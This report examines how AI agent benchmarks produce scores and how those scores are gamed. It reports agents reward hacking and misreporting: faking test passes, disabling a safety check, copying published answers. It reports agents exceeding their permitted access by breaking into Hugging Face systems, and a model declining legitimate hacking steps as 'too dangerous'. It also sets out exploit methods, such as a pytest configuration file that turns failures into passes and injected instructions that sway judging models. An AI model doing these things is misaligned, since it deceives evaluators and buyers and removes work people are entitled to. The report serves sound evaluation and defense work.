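# Benchmark gaming, the benchmark-to-deployment gap, and trust in enterprise agent evaluation

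## How an agent benchmark produces a score, and what a buyer infers from it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or business software. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking the results. It usually yields a single number, the percentage of tasks the agent completed. AI developers publish these percentages when they release a new model, and companies use them when choosing what to buy. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, agent benchmarks guide "model selection, investment, and deployment".

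The percentage resembles an exam mark. It comes out of several layers of software, though, and each of them can change the result.

### One coding task from start to score

SWE-bench is probably the most widely cited coding benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and selected those that the project had accepted, that fixed a reported problem and that changed the project's tests. From these, they kept only those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This set is called SWE-bench Verified.

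One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user had reported that Django's login function needlessly queries the database when a login attempt contains no username. The programmer who originally fixed the problem added two lines that make the function stop if the username or password is missing.

An agent that attempts this task receives the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot damage other systems and where every run can begin from the same state. Around the model sits the scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model requests a search for the login function, the scaffold carries out the search and returns the result, the model requests an edit, and the loop continues until the model stops or runs out of time. A separate piece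 of software, the harness, sets up the tasks, runs the agent on them and collects the results. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, has "evaluation harness" for the harness and "agent harness" for the scaffold.)

The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The harness applies the patch to the code and runs the grader, the part of the benchmark that decides whether the agent did the task. In SWE-bench the grader is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, and catch any damage to the rest of the project. The agent never sees the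 tests, and it gets no credit for the task if any of them fails.

In the original SWE-bench, the average task has a 195-word report, a codebase of 438,000 lines and about 121 tests, nine of which check the reported problem. The average human fix touches 33 lines, and the hard part is often finding where to make it.

The final step is to average the results across tasks. An agent that passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 80%, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points whether the fix takes two lines or two hundred. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counted 161 tasks among the 500 that, like the Django one, need a change of only one or two lines. An average also doesn't show where a gain came from. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points without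 knowing why.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench, working from a selection of files and without tools. By early 2026, the best agents were solving more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified.

### Four kinds of grader

Other agent benchmarks use the same design with different tasks. Many need a different grader, because only some kinds of work come with a test suite.

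**Test suites** remain the usual way to grade coding tasks. SWE-bench Pro (Deng et al.), a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, uses them for its 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Terminal-Bench also uses tests. An agent carries out its tasks through a command line, and they range from network configuration to data analysis. Each task has its own sandbox and a human-verified solution. The maintainers revise the benchmark often. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and for version 4.0 they removed eight and repaired 19.

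**A script that checks the final state** suits work that changes data on a computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 369 tasks that an agent performs with a mouse and keyboard on an ordinary desktop computer, simulated in a virtual machine. One task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. When the agent stops, a script checks whether any remain. This is stricter than accepting the agent's own report. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with a message that it has booked a flight, but the evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

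**A text match** is the simplest grader. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, tool use and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one correct answer, and the grader checks only whether the agent's answer matches it, regardless of how the agent reached it.

A **judging model** is a second language model that reads the agent's answer, and it can handle answers with many correct wordings. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and set 812 tasks on them. *WebArena* uses text matches and state checks where these suffice. For questions such as how long a route takes on foot and by car, a judging model decides whether "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" mean the same thing.

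According to Anthropic's guide, code-based graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject correct work that doesn't match the expected pattern. Models used as graders can handle varied answers, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same answer, and need to be checked regularly against human graders.

Customer service is harder to grade than the tasks above because the work is a conversation. *J-tau* (2026) describes tau-bench as a test in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and the agent must resolve the customer's request using the company's tools and following its policy. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a task from the successor benchmark, τ2-bench. The agent failed the task as written. Anthropic thinks the customer got a better result, but an airline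 might well agree with the failing grade.

Whatever the grader, a score measures a model and a scaffold together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly in one scaffold and 57.6% in another. The higher-scoring run cost $666 and the lower-scoring run cost $1,686. The model was also set to do different amounts of reasoning in the two runs, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Because scores depend on both model and scaffold, the research group Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination. A company that buys a model and builds its own scaffold may be using a combination that has no benchmark score.

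### From score to purchase

A buyer who picks an agent for its high score is making four inferences, usually without spelling them out:

1. The score is high, so the agent did the tasks.
2. The agent did the tasks, so it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
3. It has the ability, so it can do our company's tasks.
4. It can do our tasks, so it will behave well in daily use.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. When it happens, a buyer can't infer from the score that the agent completed the tasks. In SWE-bench, for example, the tests run in the same container as the agent's patch, so an agent could leave Django's login function unchanged and submit a file that changes how the tests report their results. Wang and colleagues built a tool to search for such flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without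 solving a single task. A score earned this way isn't evidence of ability either, so it doesn't support the later inferences.

Even if the agent did fix the bug, it may not be able to fix bugs in general. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and found that weak construct validity was a recurring complaint. One of its examples is a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition.

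Memorization causes a similar problem for coding agents. SWE-bench's tasks and solutions are public, and models train on public code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of the Django task and a fragment of the report, the model produced the two-line fix, with the correct file and function. An agent that remembers a fix can pass the tests by actually fixing the bug, but the result is poor evidence that it can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet.

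Even without memorisation, a score measures performance on particular tasks, not a fixed quantity of skill. Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed 83.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose makers sought harder and more varied tasks. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the first would think the agent much more capable than a buyer who saw only the second.

The last two inferences are affected by the deployment gap, which is the difference between an agent's performance on a benchmark and its performance on real work in a company. SWE-bench Pro gives some early evidence of this gap because 276 of its tasks come from startups' private code. In the tests that Deng and colleagues ran in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. The private tasks may be harder, so these differences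 do not isolate the gap, and the scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a best result of 80.3% on the public tasks and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Still, a buyer in 2025 who assumed that the public scores would hold for private code would have been badly wrong. *TerminalWorld* (2026) raises the same doubt about command-line benchmarks, whose tasks often differ from practitioners' routine work.

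To work well in daily use, an agent must succeed at a task consistently, but an average score doesn't measure consistency. An agent that scores 75% might succeed on the same three quarters of the tasks every time, in which case its users soon learn which tasks to give it. Or it might have a 75% chance of succeeding on each task. If the runs are independent, it then has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row on a given task, and about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Measuring k-run consistency, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs, distinguishes these two cases.

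Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks. To make the marking fair, Deng and colleagues gave the agents a list of requirements for each task and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests required. They acknowledge that real software work often comes without such detail. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models still struggle to work out what a user intends and to respect unwritten constraints. Cognition sells a coding agent and was introducing its own benchmark, so it had an interest in criticizing existing ones, but its complaint is consistent with the vagueness that Deng and colleagues removed from their tasks.

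Competition further weakens all four inferences. Goodhart's law is the rule that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A test with good construct validity can lose it once enough money depends on the result. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. For SWE-bench, *SWE-rebench* (2025) lists elaborate prompts, automatic retries, generating several solutions and choosing the best, and scaffolds that teams tuned on parts of the benchmark itself. None of this has to involve cheating, and some of it improves agents, but it can raise an agent's score more than its usefulness to a company with other tasks.

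People who accept that scores can mislead a buyer disagree about the remedy. Wang and colleagues argue that designers must build benchmarks to withstand attack, like any other system that handles untrusted programs. Others think faulty tests and unclear instructions are errors that careful auditors can find and correct. A third group argues that even a secure, error-free benchmark would measure the wrong things for a business. Still others, drawing on practitioners' experience, believe that a company must rely on running its own tests and supervising the agent at work.

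## The view that benchmarks must be built to withstand attack

The case for treating agent benchmarks as a security problem comes mainly from Hao Wang, Hanchen Li, Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. In their May 2026 paper, they argue that benchmarks must be "secure by design". Designers should assume from the start that an agent may take any route to a high score that the software leaves open. The group's automated auditor, BenchJack, looks for such routes.

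Proponents of this view point out that agents tend to take the easiest path to a high score, which is sometimes to exploit the grader. Agents have unusual opportunities to do this, because they often write files, install programs and run commands on the same system that later marks their work. Graders of coding tasks also usually have to run the agent's code to find out whether it works. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, call this "adversarial measurement", because the agent can tamper with the system that measures it.

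Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' version histories. Besides misleading scores, the group worries that researchers may put effort into methods that only appear to work, and that if a model learns to exploit graders in training, it may behave similarly elsewhere.

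Wang and colleagues want designers to look for flaws before anyone uses a benchmark, and they offer a 30-question checklist as well as the auditor. They argue that searching transcripts for cheating after agents have run comes too late, adds cost to every run and depends on detectors that other researchers have found unreliable. Inspecting every benchmark by hand is also impractical, since new ones appear each month.

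### How one added file can pass SWE-bench

SWE-bench runs its tests in the container (an isolated software environment) that holds the agent's patch. To guard against an agent that edits the tests, the harness first restores the official versions of the files that the project's programmers changed when they updated the tests for the fix. It restores only those files, so any new file that the agent's patch adds elsewhere stays in the container during testing.

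Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest. When pytest starts, it automatically loads a configuration file with a particular name. Developers usually use this file for tasks such as preparing data that several tests share. The file can also contain code that pytest calls after each test, and this code can change the result that pytest records.

An agent can therefore submit a patch that contains only this file and leaves the bug unfixed. The harness applies the patch, restores the listed files and starts pytest, which loads the agent's file. Some tests fail because the bug is still there, but the agent's code changes each failure to a pass before pytest writes its report. The harness reads the report and records the task as solved.

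The nine-line file contains nothing about the bug, so an agent can reuse it unchanged in the next task. The grader's flaw is that it accepts a report from a place where the agent's code was running, even though the tests themselves may be good. In computer security terms, the report crosses a trust boundary, the line between the parts of a system that its owner can rely on and the parts that someone else may control.

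Moving the tests to a clean container doesn't solve this. Houlamy and colleagues explain that the SWE-bench harness already applies the patch in a fresh container, so nothing the agent left running can interfere, but the patch brings the file with it. According to a comment they found in the harness's own code, a patch can also print false passing results. The harness catches this only when the test command also ends with an error.

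### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed past reports of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

- Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. In SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, an agent can replace the program that will later run the tests.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference answers. The makers of NetArena, a benchmark for network administration, keep 5,000 questions with their answers in a public code repository.
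- Remote code execution: the grader runs text from the agent as code. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent can submit an "answer" containing code that switches off the comparison with the correct result.
- Prompt injection: the agent's answer goes into a judging model's instructions without any clear separation. On some WebArena tasks, an agent can add a sentence to its answer that orders the judge to mark it correct.
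- Weak string matching: a text match accepts too much. On many WebArena tasks, an agent can get credit with a long list of numbers that happens to include the right one.
- Gaps in the grading logic: the grading code gives credit without checking the work. In FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of workplace tasks, an agent passes if it sends any final message at all.
- Trusting untrusted output: the grader accepts results from a place where the agent could have changed them. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of coding tasks that last up to 20 hours, the harness reads the score from a file that the agent can write.
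- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task doesn't require. AgentBench's database tasks run in a container that can control the host machine's other containers, so an agent that exploits the grader there could take over the whole machine.

The boundaries between these classes are loose. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench file to illustrate isolation failure but classify it in their results as trusting untrusted output. Flaws also combine, so internet access that may be harmless on its own becomes a shortcut once somebody has published the answers online. Remote code execution was the most severe class of flaw the audit found. Prompt injection and weak string matching were the mildest, partly because their effect depends on the kind of task and on the judging model.

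Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and Houlamy and colleagues describe a problem that the list doesn't name directly. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. This lets one test interfere with another, a fault that even a grader well separated from the agent could have.

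### How the audit works

BenchJack is a program that guides a coding agent, in this study Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the coding agent obtains the benchmark's code and works out where an evaluation starts, which functions do the scoring, where the task files are, and what environment the tested agent works in. It also lists all the tasks and every point at which the tested agent's output reaches the grader.

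The auditing agent then scans the code for each of the eight classes of flaw. Conventional scanning programs help with patterns that are easy to search for, such as a command that runs text as code. They help less with gaps in the grading logic, because the auditor has to understand what the grader was supposed to check to recognize a gap. For each flaw, the agent records the location, the severity and the tasks affected.

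In the last stage, exploit construction, the agent writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. A second step checks the program against the audit's rules and records the tasks on which it succeeded. This stage takes more resources than writing a list of suspected flaws, but it gives much better evidence, because an auditor can misread code and report a flaw that doesn't exist, while a program that scores 100% without doing any work shows that the flaw is real.

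The result depends on the rules, since anyone can get a perfect score by editing the grader before the evaluation begins. Wang and colleagues allow an exploit to use only the information and actions available to an agent during an official run. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its code beforehand. It must use the benchmark's own scaffold if a working one exists, and otherwise a scaffold with no more tools than the published examples. The auditor's instructions also forbid memorized answers and downloaded files.

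When a benchmark has its own scaffold, the exploit replaces the language model with a simple program that sends prepared replies. The scaffold handles these replies as it would a model's requests to run a command or open a page. The exploits therefore show that a certain series of permitted actions leads to a passing grade, but they don't record what any model chose to do.

Two of the exploits stretch these rules. MLE-bench consists of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Its makers split the original data into a public part and a secret test part with a procedure that gives the same split every time. The exploit downloads the original data, repeats the split and recovers the secret answers, although the instructions prohibit downloads. A real agent could do the same, because MLE-bench gives it internet access.

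The WebArena exploit is more questionable, so its 100% in the results below is less reliable than the other scores. The program that stands in for the agent's model also receives the requests meant for the judging model, and replies that the answers are correct. A real agent has no such control over the judge, though it could try to influence the verdict through its answer.

### What the audit found

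BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws and produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks. The table gives each benchmark's hack rate, the share of its tasks on which the exploit got a passing grade without solving the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading method | Main flaw | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Test suite | Trusting untrusted output | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Test suite and a program that reads its output | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output | 100% |
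| FrontierSWE | 17 | Test suite and scoring script | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | Test suite | Isolation failure | 100% |
| OSWorld | 369 | Script | Trusting untrusted output | 100% |
| WebArena | 812 | Web page checks and judging model | Answers shipped with the test, weak string matching | 100% |
| NetArena | 5,030 | Script | Remote code execution | 99.4% |
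| MLE-bench | 75 | Script | Answers shipped with the test, gaps in the grading logic | 98.7% |
| SkillsBench | 88 | Test suite | Isolation failure | 89.8% |
| AgentBench | 903 | Varies by task | Remote code execution | 33.2% |

Wang and colleagues write that only AgentBench is below 90%. SkillsBench is also just below 90%, at 79 of 88 tasks, but its nine failures came from trouble loading container files, not from the grader. The paper lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench, while its detailed results report success on 241 out of 241. For SWE-bench Pro, the audit covered 731 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks. These details don't change the overall finding.

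AgentBench's rate is low because the benchmark combines several unrelated kinds of task and the exploit works only on the database tasks. The exploit passed all 300 of those, so the low rate isn't a sign of good security. A single reply from the agent replaces the function that compares answers, and every later database task then passes automatically.

The exploits for other benchmarks are similarly indirect. On Terminal-Bench, the agent replaces a standard download program with a fake one. When the harness later uses the fake program to fetch the testing software, it receives a modified version that reports success. On OSWorld, the grader for one task reads a desktop setting from the agent's virtual machine, which should be separate from the grader, and runs the setting's contents as code. An agent that puts its own code there can take control of the grader's computer and change the scores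 of all the remaining tasks. On WebArena, the agent's browser can open files on the computer where it runs, including those with the expected answers.

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and which of these a flaw does matters far more than the total number of flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, a flaw in a single task can add at most 0.2 percentage points to a score, so an agent would need to find and exploit 50 such flaws to gain ten points. The flaw in how the harness reads test results can add up to 100 points, and the agent can use the same file on every task. Wang and colleagues found relatively few isolation failures, but these tended to expose whole benchmarks. Remote code execution and gaps in the grading logic were more common, but usually required separate work for each task.

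A careful reviewer can also easily miss a flaw of this kind. Someone could read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, correct every unclear description and faulty test, and still leave the hack rate at 100%, because the problem is in the software that the tasks share. Fixing it can mean rebuilding that software. When Wang and colleagues tried to patch the ten benchmarks, new exploits still worked on several that poorly separated the agent from the grader.

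The group had announced earlier results in April 2026. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported hack rates of about 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. GAIA isn't among the ten benchmarks in the May paper. For OSWorld, the May paper reports an exploit that works on all 369 tasks. The increase from 73% shows that a hack rate is a minimum, since a better exploit may work on more tasks.

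In an interview with Buntz, Wang blamed the way people build benchmarks. Traditional software projects had a separate stage for designing the system, Wang said, but "a lot of current agent benchmarks ignore those stages entirely".

### Possible cheating and actual cheating

The audit results in the table don't show that published benchmark scores are worthless, because BenchJack had instructions to cheat. It had also read the source code, including the grader and in some cases the answers, and could look for weaknesses before the evaluation began. An agent in a normal SWE-bench run has instructions to fix a bug and never sees the tests. Wang and colleagues call the audit "clairvoyant" and acknowledge that they didn't show frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of the exploits hard to devise.

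The published scores are also some evidence that the most powerful exploits are not widely used. An agent that submitted the nine-line file on every SWE-bench task would score close to 100%. The best agents in early 2026 scored a little over 80%, and scores had risen for more than two years as models improved. We would expect this pattern if agents were mostly solving the tasks. Agents could still be cheating on a minority of tasks, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did.

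Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a flaw normally produces a misleading score only if the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An agent's score isn't inflated if it opens a file of hidden answers but doesn't use them in its submission, or if it copies the answers but gets no credit. BenchJack shows that shortcuts exist and that graders give credit for them, but not whether ordinary agents use them.

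Where a fair comparison is possible, Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as a difference between two scores on the same task:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score without it. BenchJack's exploits make the difference between them as large as possible, because a program with prepared replies can't do the tasks and would score about zero without cheating. A capable agent can gain less. If it can honestly solve 80% of SWE-bench Verified, cheating can add at most 20 points. A hack rate of 100% therefore doesn't establish how far off a published score is.

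Most of the source code is public, which weakens the objection about access to it. Houlamy and colleagues also assume that an agent may know how a benchmark grades its work, either from its training data or from a website it can reach. To test whether a real model could find exploits, they told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, without solving them. In half of the 360 attempts, the model had no access to the grader's scripts. The model's safeguards intervened in 264 attempts, but in 71 of the 96 that it completed, it passed the original grader without solving the task. Houlamy and colleagues note that 96 attempts are too few for a general claim, but the results do suggest that a strong model can devise such exploits when asked to.

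Agents sometimes attack systems without being asked to. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for material related to their tasks.

Wang and colleagues' main answer to the objection is that a score doesn't show readers how the agent got it. An agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified may have fixed 400 bugs, or it may have fixed 300 and faked the results of another 100. A company that sees the score has, in their words, "no principled way to distinguish between the two". On this view, critics of the benchmark don't need to prove that a particular agent cheated, because full marks alone can't establish ability if a program with no ability can get them.

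This is convincing when a developer publishes only a percentage, but less so when the developer also releases the agent's patches and transcripts. Anyone who looked at the patch from the SWE-bench exploit would see a short configuration file and no attempt at a fix. Other exploits would be harder to spot, and Houlamy and colleagues warn that an agent could write a transcript that misleads a monitor. Still, the audit gives a buyer good reason to ask for patches and transcripts, though no basis for marking down the score of a developer who can supply them.

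### Keeping the answers away from the agent's code

The remedy, on this view, is privilege separation, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A benchmark built this way keeps the agent's code away from both the expected answers and the program that decides the result. Organizers of programming contests have long had to run code from strangers, and Houlamy and colleagues cite a survey of contest graders that recommends strictly separating the submitted program from the grading software. Separation is harder with agents because an agent may hand over a whole altered environment rather than a single program.

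A stronger container or virtual machine wouldn't be enough. These are designed to stop a program from breaking out, but most of the exploits above use access that the benchmark provides. The SWE-bench file would work just as well inside the most secure virtual machine, because the harness itself carries the file in and then reads the false report.

Several existing systems only partly separate the agent from the grader. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the agent's own container. DeepSWE runs them in a separate container, but the harness first applies the agent's patch there, including any files the patch adds. In the standard task format of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the scoring code runs in the agent's container but under a different user account. Daniel Kang reported in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that an agent could pass every test in SWE-Lancer, another coding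 benchmark, by overwriting the test files.

Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench to make the separation complete. In one of their examples, a DeepSWE task, the agent must extend a small programming language to pick out every second letter of a text, so that "abcdef" gives "ace". An ordinary test contains both the input and the expected result, and runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench sends only the input to the environment where that code runs, and the code returns a value. A separate program, which the agent's code can't reach, compares the value with "ace". A message from the agent's code that all tests have passed has no effect.

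Tests of hacking ability may need very strong security. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find a vulnerability in a program. The agent discovers that its container gives it access to the software that manages containers on the host computer, and uses this access to read the answers to every task without analyzing the program. The paper concludes that the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-tested cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux system, the benchmark may be easier to break than the library. A benchmark that was secure at its release might not stay secure as agents improve, so its designers would have to keep strengthening its defenses.

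Even perfect separation doesn't help if the grader accepts wrong answers. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to count the tokens (the small units of text that language models process) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file. In an attack by Houlamy and colleagues, the agent wrote a file containing every number below ten million and passed without touching the grader or seeing the answer. At least 34 of the 180 tasks they converted to SplitBench had tests that accepted work that didn't solve the task.

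Published answers cause a similar problem. Shao and colleagues describe a task that asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a well-known published design and received full marks without needing to attack the benchmark. The transcript showed no sign that it had searched for a solution. To prevent such cases, someone has to examine the task and decide what should count as solving it.

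## The view that errors in benchmarks can be found and corrected

A different view treats cheating as one of several kinds of measurement error. Its supporters include government evaluators, academic researchers and the maintainers of some benchmarks. They want evaluators to examine tasks closely for faults, count how often faults in a benchmark affect a result, correct what they can and report the rest. They accept that graders have security holes, but they want to know which ones agents use in practice. They also care about faults unrelated to cheating, such as tasks that no agent could pass.

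### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluates AI models for the government. In late 2025, CAISI's Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search through the center's old transcripts. These are full records of agents' messages, tool calls and results. CAISI had collected them for other purposes, so they show what agents did in ordinary evaluations.

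CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. An agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI explains in its *Background* that the evaluator's intent is what matters, because an unintended solution distorts the score regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

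Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the rules to satisfy the grader without fulfilling the purpose of the task. The table shows how often each led to a passing grade.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Category | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
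| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote special code for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Cybench contains 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each one, the agent must find a secret piece of text called a flag. Competitors have posted solutions to many of the challenges online. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found. CAISI counted three successes of this kind by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's earlier model o3 and none by the other models.

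The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are old, so newer versions of the software already contain the fixes. On two tasks, o3 read a newer version and used it. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made a safety check fail under certain conditions. The bug report suggested removing some duplicate data, but the model turned off the check instead, and the tests passed.

CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a specific known vulnerability and prove it by causing a visible effect on a server. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only for that effect, so it passed the attempt. CAISI's version has just 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few, so the 4.8% probably reflects those tasks more than the models.

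CAISI's staff confirmed every success they counted but may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. The percentages also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later studies report higher rates.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited SWE-bench's test files, which the harness restores before grading. On the same benchmark, o3 tried adding a file that changes how Python starts up, so that the tests would load a newer copy of the software. o3's attempts never worked, but BenchJack, the Berkeley group's auditor, passed all 500 tasks with a similar trick. A low rate of successful cheating is therefore partly due to the benchmark's defenses and the agents' lack of skill at getting around them.

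### How the transcript review works

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that uses language models to read them first (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

Each reviewing model receives a rubric, a transcript, the original grade and the intended solution. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating known to be possible on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for anything new. The transcript includes the agent's tool calls and their results. For SWE-bench, the intended solution is the fix that the project's programmers wrote.

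The reviewing model then reports any cheating it found. For each case, it gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also indicate that the cheating led directly to a pass.

Several models review the same transcript (CAISI's diagram shows three), and the tool averages their scores, which reduces the effect of an occasional mistake by one reviewer. CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. For example, it would include a case scored 9, 7 and 2, which averages 6.

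Showing reviewers the intended solution helps because unusual behavior isn't always cheating. Designers of hacking challenges hide flags in many ways, so an agent that finds one in a strange place may have done what the designer wanted. Reviewers that didn't know the intended route often mistook a proper solution for a shortcut. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, their reliability improved significantly once they could compare the agent's route with the designer's. Reviewers also had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had passed, so the tool gives them the result.

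People then look up the messages the reviewers cited and decide whether the agent really cheated. They save their decisions and use them to check later versions of the tool. CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers that might, for example, flag every internet search, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but is unlikely to see a case that no reviewer flagged. When the reviewers disagreed about a transcript, CAISI took this as a sign that a rubric rule might be unclear.

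Checking only the flagged cases can't show how many the tool missed. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that people also read a sample of unflagged transcripts, ideally without knowing whether the tool flagged them. The guide, written by the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and others, covers more than cheating. In its main example, a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks, and the transcripts showed that it had sometimes declined to take key steps because they were "too dangerous". Its score understated its ability because it also partly reflected its willingness to do the tasks.

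*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) estimates that a human reader needs to read at least about 75 transcripts to rule out a flaw that affects 5% of them. If the reader notices the flaw 80% of the time, as the paper assumes, each transcript has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of revealing it, and the chance of reading all 75 without noticing it is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. An automated reviewer that catches half of the cases needs to read at least about 120.

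To rule out a flaw as rare as the 0.1% in CAISI's table, the same human reader would have to read more than 3,700 transcripts without finding it, which is over seven full runs of SWE-bench Verified. Human spot checks are therefore very unlikely to detect cheating as rare as CAISI found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

### Correcting the evaluation

CAISI used its findings to change how it runs evaluations. Its coding evaluations are now fully offline. Agents on hacking tasks have good reasons to go online, such as installing software and reading documentation, so CAISI lets them install packages and visit approved sites.

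It also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench instructions told agents not to look up extra details about the vulnerability, but didn't say they had to exploit it. The new ones warn that agents will fail if they crash the server any other way. Clearer rules also made the reviewing models raise fewer false alarms.

CAISI suggests discarding runs in which the agent still cheats if such runs are rare. If they are common, the evaluator can add a judging model to the grader to fail any run that breaks the rules. CAISI also warns against overly strict rules, since an evaluation that bans methods a human expert would use may underestimate what the agent could do at work.

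### Checking the benchmark itself

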